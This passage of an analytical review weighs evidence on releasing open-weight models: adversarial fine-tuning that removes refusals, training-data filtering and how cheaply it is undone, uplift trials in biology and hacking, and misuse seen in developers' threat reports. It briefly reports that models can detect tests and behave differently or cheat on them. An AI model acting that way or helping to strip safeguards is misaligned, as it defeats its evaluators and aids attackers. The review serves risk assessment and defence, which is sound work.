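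The results may not carry over to stronger models either. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. Thinking Machines expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to make sure the model has little dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing documents related to biological threats from the training text and training language models from scratch on the rest. Their strictest filter searched for suspicious terms and removed about 8% of the documents. For part of the training, they used a less strict version that passed suspicious documents to a small AI classifier,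 which could approve harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers tested the models with harmless biology questions related to dangerous work. On the standard multiple-choice version of the test, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model did not see the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

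They then trained the filtered models on the missing material. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, each a small update to the weights, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, quickly became ineffective even when the further training used ordinary text, while the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge after such training.

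That is a large improvement, but on a low standard. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to do 100 could probably do thousands. Each of their runs took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The data may be a bigger obstacle. The dataset they used and its accompanying test cost their creators more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

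The safeguard failed when the researchers supplied the information along with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well because they could still understand and use facts they had not learned during training. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but every defence in the study failed when the researchers combined supplied information with further training.

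How much this failure matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. A trained microbiologist, who knows which papers to look for, could plausibly still get useful help from a filtered model, while a novice would be more likely to supply the wrong papers. But a model with a search tool might find the right ones for the novice. Casper and colleagues expect a model ignorant of a subject to search less effectively than a knowledgeable one, as is true of people, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

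Other attempts at filtering have been less successful. OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it drew from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with an OpenAI model that had not had this reduction, and found that gpt-oss still did as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The filter may have removed too little, or the wrong things.

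In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of words. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, especially those that infect people, but remained about as good at everything else. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but even for the largest, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost about $80.

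UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Vetted researchers could check such a claim before a release by trying to restore the missing abilities and recording the cost. They would need relevant data and either the weights or a very permissive hosted service. Either $80 or $200,000 would show that the safeguard can fail, but many more people could afford to defeat it at $80.

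### Who publishes these tests, and who should run them

Few developers have reported fine-tuning tests of their open models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most popular language model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations as of October that year. The documentation for six mentioned, at least briefly, removing unsafe material from the training data. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after adversarial fine-tuning. The other nine families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4.

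Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have run tests without describing them. Their count stops in October 2025, so it leaves out Inkling, which adds a second developer to the record. Z.ai, whose GLM-4.5 was among the nine, has since endorsed such tests in its framework with Concordia AI. The framework also recommends repeating tests whenever the training data, the tools or the type of release changes materially.

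UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends full-access audits, in which outside auditors can modify a model and examine its internal workings as well as send it prompts. Auditors who can only send prompts can't find out what an adversary could do by changing the weights, so they are likely to underestimate the worst case. The institute's researchers rate these audits and filtering the training data as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models, though they describe their ratings as best guesses.

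A research-only stage is one way to give outside auditors this access, and their independence is a good reason to do so. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both wanted to release their models, and each made the fine-tuned versions and judged the results itself. Auditors could check whether a developer had stopped training too early or chosen flattering comparisons.

But outsiders are less well equipped than developers. Few universities could spend a million dollars on one adversarial study, and none has OpenAI's training system. If a university team failed to make a model dangerous, that would be weaker evidence than the same failure by OpenAI. A developer could reduce the problem by lending auditors its training system and staff, and letting the auditors decide what to try. The weights could then stay on the developer's servers, which would also reduce the risk of a leak like LLaMA's.

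Auditors also need time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai used its two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen safety controls. Two weeks is long enough to repeat a 17-hour training run many times, but probably too short to gather specialist data, train a model on it, have experts judge the results and fix any problems they find.

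### Why a score is only a lower bound

Tests, including fine-tuning studies, can set only a lower bound on a model's abilities. O'Brien and colleagues rightly describe their own attacks as a lower bound on the worst case, whereas Tse and colleagues say that fine-tuning studies give "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests on what people could extract from a model. Fine-tuning studies do raise the lower bound, so they are less likely than ordinary tests to miss a dangerous ability.

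OpenAI's study is good evidence about what a small criminal group could have done with gpt-oss in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about a government or a rival AI company, which might have data that OpenAI lacked. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers had achieved better results by dividing the work among several AI agents. They also did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

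Tse and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, which adds another source of error. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could appear less capable than it would be when used by a criminal, or more capable if it has found a way to cheat.

Later tools can also increase what people can do with weights that are already public. A new search tool could supply facts that a filtered model lacks, and better software for managing long tasks might help with the poor time management that limited gpt-oss.

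Comparisons with other models go out of date even faster. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. Less than a year later, TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, an open model, had completed a different simulated attack. The results are not directly comparable, but the typical ability of open models has clearly risen.

A developer that asks only whether its model is more dangerous than those already available can miss risk that builds up across releases. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points higher than the best open model before it on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each could truthfully report that it had added little, yet together they would have raised the score by 30 points. Both Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation. Even if Inkling was found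 to be no more dangerous than other open models in 2026, all of them could be more dangerous than any open model of 2025.

### Whether a worst-case test needs to predict who will attack

A finding that someone can remove a model's safeguards for $100 does not mean that anyone will. Altered copies of earlier open models do circulate, so some people clearly remove safeguards, but a laboratory study can't show how many people do this or what they want.

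Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that a developer can make a reasonable decision without forecasting public behaviour if even a determined team with a million dollars can't make the model useful for building a weapon. A model that doesn't raise the chance that an attempt succeeds causes no extra successes among the people who would have tried anyway, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand.

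This is a good argument, and probably the best reason to give researchers the weights before a release. It is weaker if the model helps attackers a little rather than not at all. Suppose a model raises the chance that a fraud succeeds from 5% to 5.2%. That means two extra victims in 1,000 attempts and 2,000 in a million, so the number of attackers matters again. The difference is also far too small for most of these tests to detect. Some of the evaluations in OpenAI's study had margins of error of several percentage points.

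A model can also change the number of people who attempt misuse without being more capable than its rivals. Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, but they concede that models might differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune. If a new model matches the best existing one but runs on a laptop instead of a rack of expensive chips, comparing scores would show no added risk, even though many more people could now use the same ability.

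The reply also applies only to reassuring results. If the researchers had found that fine-tuned gpt-oss was good at ordinary fraud or hacking, OpenAI would have needed to know whether a typical criminal had the skills to use that ability, which a test in which experts operate the model can't show.

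## Trials with people who stand in for malicious users

Researchers can estimate how much a model would help an ordinary criminal by giving volunteers a task that a malicious user would need to complete and comparing their results with and without the model. In the largest recent trials, AI helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer but had no clear effect on whether they completed a series of laboratory tasks.

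### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group attempts a task with an AI model and the internet, while the other, the control group, has only the internet. Assessors then score the results, ideally without knowing which group each volunteer was in. If 30% of the AI group and 20% of the control group succeed, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

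Researchers need a control group to tell whether volunteers who succeeded with the model would have managed just as well with a search engine. They also need to assign volunteers to the groups at random. Otherwise, the AI group might do better simply because more capable people had chosen to use AI.

A model's test score reveals little about whether a user would ask it the right question, notice a wrong answer or be able to follow its advice. Volunteers in an uplift trial have to do all of this themselves. Cornell's GPT-2 survey also involved people, but it measured how the model's text affected readers, not how much the model helped its user. Each uplift trial still represents only one kind of threat actor, as Zhang points out, so results from biology novices may not apply to other groups.

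### The Llama-2 hackathon

An early study shows why the control group matters. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which 17 people spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. Some had no background in biology, and others were graduate students in the field. They used the ordinary chat version of Meta's open model Llama-2 and a version fine-tuned to stop refusing requests.

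The organisers told participants to make their pretended malicious intentions obvious, so that the ordinary version would refuse as reliably as a future model with excellent safeguards might. The ordinary version almost always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to answer. Nobody obtained all the information they would have needed, though one person came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would help people acquire biological weapons, however good their safeguards.

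The hackathon tested the effect of removing a model's refusals, but it had no group using only a search engine, so it could not show whether either version of the model was more useful than one. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the evidence behind a proposal to ban powerful open models, objected to policy arguments that relied on an experiment with no control group. One of the hackathon paper's authors replied that a group using only Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The author agreed that, without that group, the paper did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by its warning about future models.

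That warning may well be right, but it depends mostly on a forecast of how much models will improve, and 17 people's experiences with a 2023 model are weak evidence for such a forecast.

### Large gains on computer-based biology problems

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did include a control group. The researchers, from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity. These ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. In the AI condition, they could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the control condition, they could search the web but had to avoid search engines' AI summaries.

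Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

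The exception was a set of virology tasks for which every participant received the most important research paper. The researchers suspect this left the models with less to add. If so, a model may be most useful to people who don't know where to find the relevant research.

The gain is large, but it comes from a small and unusual group. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with AI and without it. The researchers randomly assigned only the other 47, who did the programming tasks. Alternating is a sensible way to allow for differences in ability, but ten people can't represent the public very well. Some participants also had experience testing AI models, so they may have been better than most novices at getting help from AI.

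Even so, the novices left much of the models' ability unused. On one set of molecular biology problems, novices with AI scored 25%, while a model working alone scored 49%. More skilled users, or people who trusted the models more, might have gained more.

The models had their usual safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants who used AI did not indicate that these had caused them difficulty. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that safeguards barely hinder dangerous use. That conclusion is a little strong, because the participants were answering technical questions, which a filter might allow even if it would block someone openly planning an attack.

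### No clear gain in the laboratory

Doing an experiment is harder than answering a question about it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also helps with hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

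Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out the methods without help from other people. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

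The main measure was whether a volunteer completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, which 68.8% did successfully with AI and 55.3% without, but even this difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

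After seeing these results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

So few volunteers completed the core tasks that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Given the control group's actual success rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. According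 to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, recommends stating clearly what a trial was too small to show. This matters especially for release decisions, because a developer could easily present "no significant difference" as "no difference".

The laboratory trial neither clearly confirms nor flatly contradicts the result on computer-based problems. Converting the computer-based trial's odds ratio to the laboratory trial's scale, from a baseline accuracy of 5%, gives an interval of about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is the most natural reading, though the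 trials also differed in their participants, their tasks and how they measured success.

### Was the problem the volunteers' hands or the models' advice?

A later analysis of the volunteers' chats and notebooks makes it less convincing that novices in the laboratory trial were held back by a lack of hands-on skill, which better models would do little to change. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined a task that began with a planning step on a computer. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got this step right. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the laboratory bench.

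The notebooks showed that only 29 people had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original data implied. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

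In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak also warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on people's lack of laboratory experience for protection. Most of these critics work at SecureBio, which exists to reduce biological risks, but the evidence from the notebooks is specific and fairly persuasive. The null result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but much weaker evidence about a model released at the end of 2026.

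### A trial with simulated cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial on hacking from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to attempt three simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Half the participants could use AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it, and most of the estimated differences were not statistically significant.

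| | Biology problems on a computer | Laboratory biology | Simulated cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices | 157 novices and people with technical skills |
| Measure | Accuracy | Completing three core tasks | Completing the easiest attack |
| Without AI | About 5% | 6.6% | Not given in the summary |
| With AI | Over 17% | 5.2% | 18 points higher for novices, 5 points higher for technical participants |
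| Uncertainty | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Differences mostly not significant |

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think this help gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. If so, a model could increase both the number of people who seriously attempt an attack and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The trial couldn't directly measure the effect on how many people try, because every participant had already agreed to.

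### How skill, time and tools change the result

Uplift depends on the model, who uses it, for how long, and what their performance is compared with. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run these trials. One said that people who had never used AI would probably gain little from it at first, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it.

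The laboratory trial supports this concern. Its volunteers received four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, the people who used AI most were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice might not have been enough.

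Knowledge of the subject could increase or reduce uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the hacking trial, the estimated gains were larger for novices, who had more to learn. A developer therefore can't assume that a trial with novices will show the highest or lowest uplift.

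Longer trials are more realistic but harder to control. Volunteers may compare notes, and people in the control group can use AI at home. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI to study. The model may also change. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a hosted model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. If the model changes partway through a trial, volunteers who start in different months are effectively using different models.

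The result also depends on the tools available to the control group. All three recent trials compared people using AI with people working without it. That comparison is suited to testing whether AI matters at all, but it doesn't measure the marginal risk of an open release. To measure that, the developer could give the control group the best open model already available. The uplift would probably be smaller, so the trial would need more volunteers to detect it.

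A trial also measures only how well users do with AI at the time. One interviewee complained that people confuse this with how well users would do after a few years of practice. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the trial and tighten the safeguards if the result changes. Users' later performance matters more for an open release, but nobody can measure it in advance.

### What volunteers cannot reproduce

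Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit the malicious people they are most concerned about, so they use students, professionals or experts, whose motives and constraints are different. Some of these differences lead a trial to overestimate the danger and others to underestimate it.

The most obvious difference is intent. Trial participants attempt the task because researchers asked them to, so the results contain almost no information about how many members of the public would try. Intent also affects effort. Most of the people who answered the written biology questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for doing well. The laboratory volunteers got a bonus for completing the study protocol. Someone with a grievance or an ideology might work much harder than either group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can dramatically affect performance.

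A determined attacker might also spend far longer on the task than the volunteers did. The laboratory trial was exceptionally long for this kind of research, but a volunteer who attended every session spent only 156 hours there, and the rules forbade studying the tasks at home. An attacker working full time would reach that total in about a month and could then keep going, take a course or find a more knowledgeable partner.

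Trials with volunteers probably overestimate how often real attempts would succeed, because volunteers don't have to worry about being arrested. They can ask a model anything, order what they need from the organisers and try again as often as they like. A criminal has to hide purchases and searches, and may give up after nearly being caught.

These trials may also overestimate success because they provide the materials. Active Site's volunteers worked in a stocked laboratory and chose supplies from a list. The researchers deliberately left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they caution that the results don't show that a novice could do the whole project alone. The effect on the estimate of uplift is less clear, because a model might help a lot with those missing steps or not at all.

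Finally, volunteers have to attempt an assigned task, whereas attackers choose their own targets and methods. Nearly everyone in the hacking trial failed the harder attacks, but a real criminal who found a company too difficult to hack would usually move on to an easier one. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly said that if a trial finds no uplift on one route to causing harm, untested routes could still be dangerous.

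Because these errors run in different directions, a developer can't just adjust a trial's result up or down to predict public misuse. It can use the result to estimate how much a model helps a particular kind of person with a particular task, which is much closer to misuse than a test score is.

### What a research-only stage adds

Researchers don't need a model's weights to run an uplift trial. All three recent trials used models that stayed on their developers' servers, and the laboratory trial even had versions without safety filters. But the weights would let researchers run some trials that are difficult or impossible with hosted access.

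Researchers with the weights could remove the model's refusals themselves. In the hacking trial, half of the people using AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests to get past them. This slowed them down, so the trial may have underestimated how much an open model would help someone who downloaded a version that never refused. Researchers could compare three groups: one with only the internet, one with the model as released, and one with an altered version. This design would measure what the hackathon measured and also address its critics' objections.

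Researchers with the weights would also depend less on the developer. In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), OpenAI provided access to the models and technical assistance. Such help is useful, but the company can also withdraw it. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee said that a contract could protect the right to publish, but getting one depends on the researchers' bargaining power. A research-only agreement with a publication veto, like OpenAI's for GPT-2, could also block publication.

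Another advantage is that the model would stay the same throughout the trial. Paskov and colleagues note that trials of hosted models could be more rigorous if companies guaranteed access to a fixed version. Researchers who run their own copy don't need this guarantee. The volunteers can use the model through an ordinary chat window while the researchers record every prompt. Because the volunteers never need the weights themselves, the trial would add little to the risk of a leak.

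Time is a bigger obstacle. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one co-author's lessons from the laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. The co-author suggests running large trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. But this plan works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial finds a problem, and the co-author acknowledges that the plan fails for releases that nobody can reverse.

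The trial has to take place before a model's weights are released openly. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, which would have been long enough for a short trial on a computer but not for an eight-week laboratory trial. Organisers could save time by designing the tasks and recruiting volunteers before the model is ready. METR reports that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once the volunteers are in place. The developer would still have to limit access to researchers until the results were in.

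## Misuse seen by developers who host their models

The logs of a hosted model record people who attempt harmful tasks by choice, which is evidence that a research-only stage can't provide. Volunteers in an uplift trial, for example, attempt a harmful task because researchers ask them to.

### What OpenAI expected of GPT-3 and what it saw

OpenAI began giving outside developers hosted access to GPT-3 in June 2020. It had already spent years studying how people might misuse language models, especially for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The company designed its rules and detection systems around the dangers that its staff and outside researchers had predicted, including misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes computer code.

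OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had since detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. Some used it for spam promoting dubious medical products, and others had it role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse, and had anticipated others but not how common they would be.

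OpenAI had also misjudged what form misuse would take. It limited the length of GPT-3's answers because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then suggested that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. Cornell's researchers had asked readers to rate whole news stories written by GPT-2, which was a reasonable choice in 2019 but would have revealed little about short posts.

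OpenAI also found that academic benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, often did not reflect the misuse it saw. Some covered one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Many used prompts in a style that real users seldom adopt, or multiple-choice questions, although real users ask a model to write something. The benchmarks also left out types of output that OpenAI had found correlated with misuse, such as erotic content.

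This is probably the clearest published comparison of expected and observed misuse, because OpenAI made the predictions, built its defences around them and then watched what people did. The result is more convincing because OpenAI was looking for political propaganda, and so was likely to find a disproportionate amount of it, yet kept finding other things.

The comparison relies on one company's account of the misuse its own systems detected. OpenAI didn't break down the hundreds of actors by purpose. A spammer who sends thousands of similar advertisements is easier to spot than a careful propagandist, so the account is good evidence that researchers had overlooked common kinds of misuse, but weaker evidence that influence operations were rare. The users also weren't representative of the public, because OpenAI had admitted people from a waiting list and reviewed what they planned to build.

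### What the 2026 threat reports describe

Influence operations did turn out to be a lasting problem, and they feature heavily in the threat reports that large developers publish about accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that wrote comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. Fraud is the other main subject of the company's reports. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers an August case in which a Cambodian network ran romance scams, fake investments and bogus police calls.

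The broadest recent account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, in which a rival secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers. The table lists three of its cases and one from OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

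| Case | What people used the model for | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scam, probably run from Cambodia (OpenAI) | Writing adverts and messages, translating, and running a chatbot that posed as a receptionist | Likely hundreds of victims a month |
| Network of more than 20 dating apps (Anthropic) | Playing over 4,700 invented people who claimed to be human | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |
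| Network of about 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) | Writing articles and slanting real ones | At least 8,913 articles, most with little sign of an audience |
| One French-speaking political hacker (Anthropic) | Building hacking tools and directing several AI agents | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

Most of these methods are old. OpenAI had already observed in its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that threat actors were adding AI to their existing methods. In one 2026 case, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, and they used ChatGPT most often to translate messages. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced much of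 its published material themselves.

Anthropic similarly found that the hackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. But the attacks now took less time and labor. Some break-ins took only two or three hours, and one person could handle dozens of victims at once. Hackers who once needed a skilled team could leave much of the work to AI agents, though people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them.

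Google's evidence supports the same conclusion. According to CyberInsider, the company reported in September that one criminal had used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a wider move from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work autonomously. Google draws partly on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, at organisations that have been attacked. Unlike a developer that relies on its own logs, Google can therefore learn about attackers who never used its models.

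People who misuse models still mostly use them to speed up old methods, but the speedup is large enough to change who can carry out a large operation. Vetted researchers who look only for new abilities could easily miss this. They would do better to measure how many hours a model saves on a familiar crime and how many victims one person could target with it.

### What the logs leave out

Developers choose interesting cases for their threat reports. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is less selective, analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

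Of these accounts, 69% had used Claude to develop hacking tools, nearly always malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, or moving between computers inside a network they had already entered. The September report, by contrast, says that in most of its hacking cases the AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Some of the difference may reflect change over time, but anyone who read only the September cases would probably overestimate how many hackers let a model run their attacks.

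Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Even this sample is selective, because they included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail.

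An actor's technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of Anthropic's own risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The most dangerous users stood out for what they asked the model to do, especially inside a victim's network. Although the score doesn't measure harm directly, the result is a reason for developers to give testers realistic operations to attempt, as well as to match testers' skills to those of an imagined attacker.

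Developers can learn much less from logs about how much harm followed. Anthropic says it can no longer observe an influence operation once it goes live, and then depends on public reporting and other companies' data. For the Cambodian romance scam, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed, which suggested they were taking thousands of dollars a day. It couldn't verify those claims, and scammers may exaggerate to their bosses. In another operation, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the text.

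Intent can be just as hard to establish. Anthropic found that a researcher in a region it doesn't serve was using Claude for work on dangerous strains of bird flu. The work could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic early, but it could also help someone cause a pandemic. The researcher appeared to belong to a credible institution, so they might well have passed a check like Meta's for OPT-175B. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

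Logs from hosted models are the most direct evidence of what share of people with access attempt misuse, but none of these reports gives that share. To calculate it, an outsider would need to know how many people used the service and how many malicious users the developer missed. Developers know, at least roughly, how many people use their service, and could publish that number alongside the number of accounts they ban.

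### Project Glasswing: hosted access for defenders

Project Glasswing gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, so the developer could monitor the model but had chosen its users. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. This is strong evidence of the model's ability, and an attacker with the same model could look for the same flaws.

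The participants, however, were there to repair software. A developer could learn from a log of their prompts how defenders search for flaws and how well the model helps them, but not which hospitals criminals would attack first or how many would try. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos-class models in the period its September report covers. The company cites the models' safeguards, but it would probably have found no such hacking anyway among users it had picked for their good intentions.

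People outside the vetted group have also tried to get access to restricted models, which is some evidence of demand for them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Other groups have tried to reach restricted models through suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

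A research-only stage could collect this kind of evidence if the developer required approved institutions to report attempted thefts of the weights. Repeated attempts would show that someone badly wanted the model, but not what they planned to do with it. The attempts would also be a reason to worry about the stage itself, since a university is probably easier to break into than the developer.

### Giving each stage its own purpose

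If vetted users can't show a developer how the public would misuse a model, the developer can plan a separate stage to find out. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in steps, with a different job for each group. In this scheme, researchers with white-box access can examine and alter a model's internal workings.

| Who gets access | Kind of access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted defenders | Hosted use | Find and repair weaknesses before the public has the model |
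| Vetted defenders | Hosted fine-tuning | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | White-box access | Learn how safeguards fail and what the model can do without them |
| The public | Monitored hosted use | Observe patterns of misuse before the controls come off |

This division is sensible because safety researchers don't have to stand in for criminals. Under it, a developer that goes straight from a research-only stage to open release skips the step most likely to reveal misuse. Thinking Machines doesn't treat the steps as a fixed sequence, and says a developer should widen access only when the evidence supports it. It hasn't yet said what evidence would be enough, though it plans to publish stop conditions. Its published case for releasing Inkling relied on tests and included no findings from monitored public use.

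The company also wants the stages to move quickly, so that what defenders learn is still relevant when the weights come out, though observing misuse takes time. Z.ai's two weeks of hosted access to GLM-5.3 might have revealed common scams. But the French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign on access keys stolen from paying customers, and the hacker's traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A developer that moves quickly could publish the weights before noticing such a person.

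### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Developers who host a fine-tuning service can learn how people would alter a model, because they can inspect the data that customers upload. For example, a developer learns a good deal about what a customer wants if that customer uploads thousands of scam conversations. Ordinary hosted use can't show how people would alter a model.

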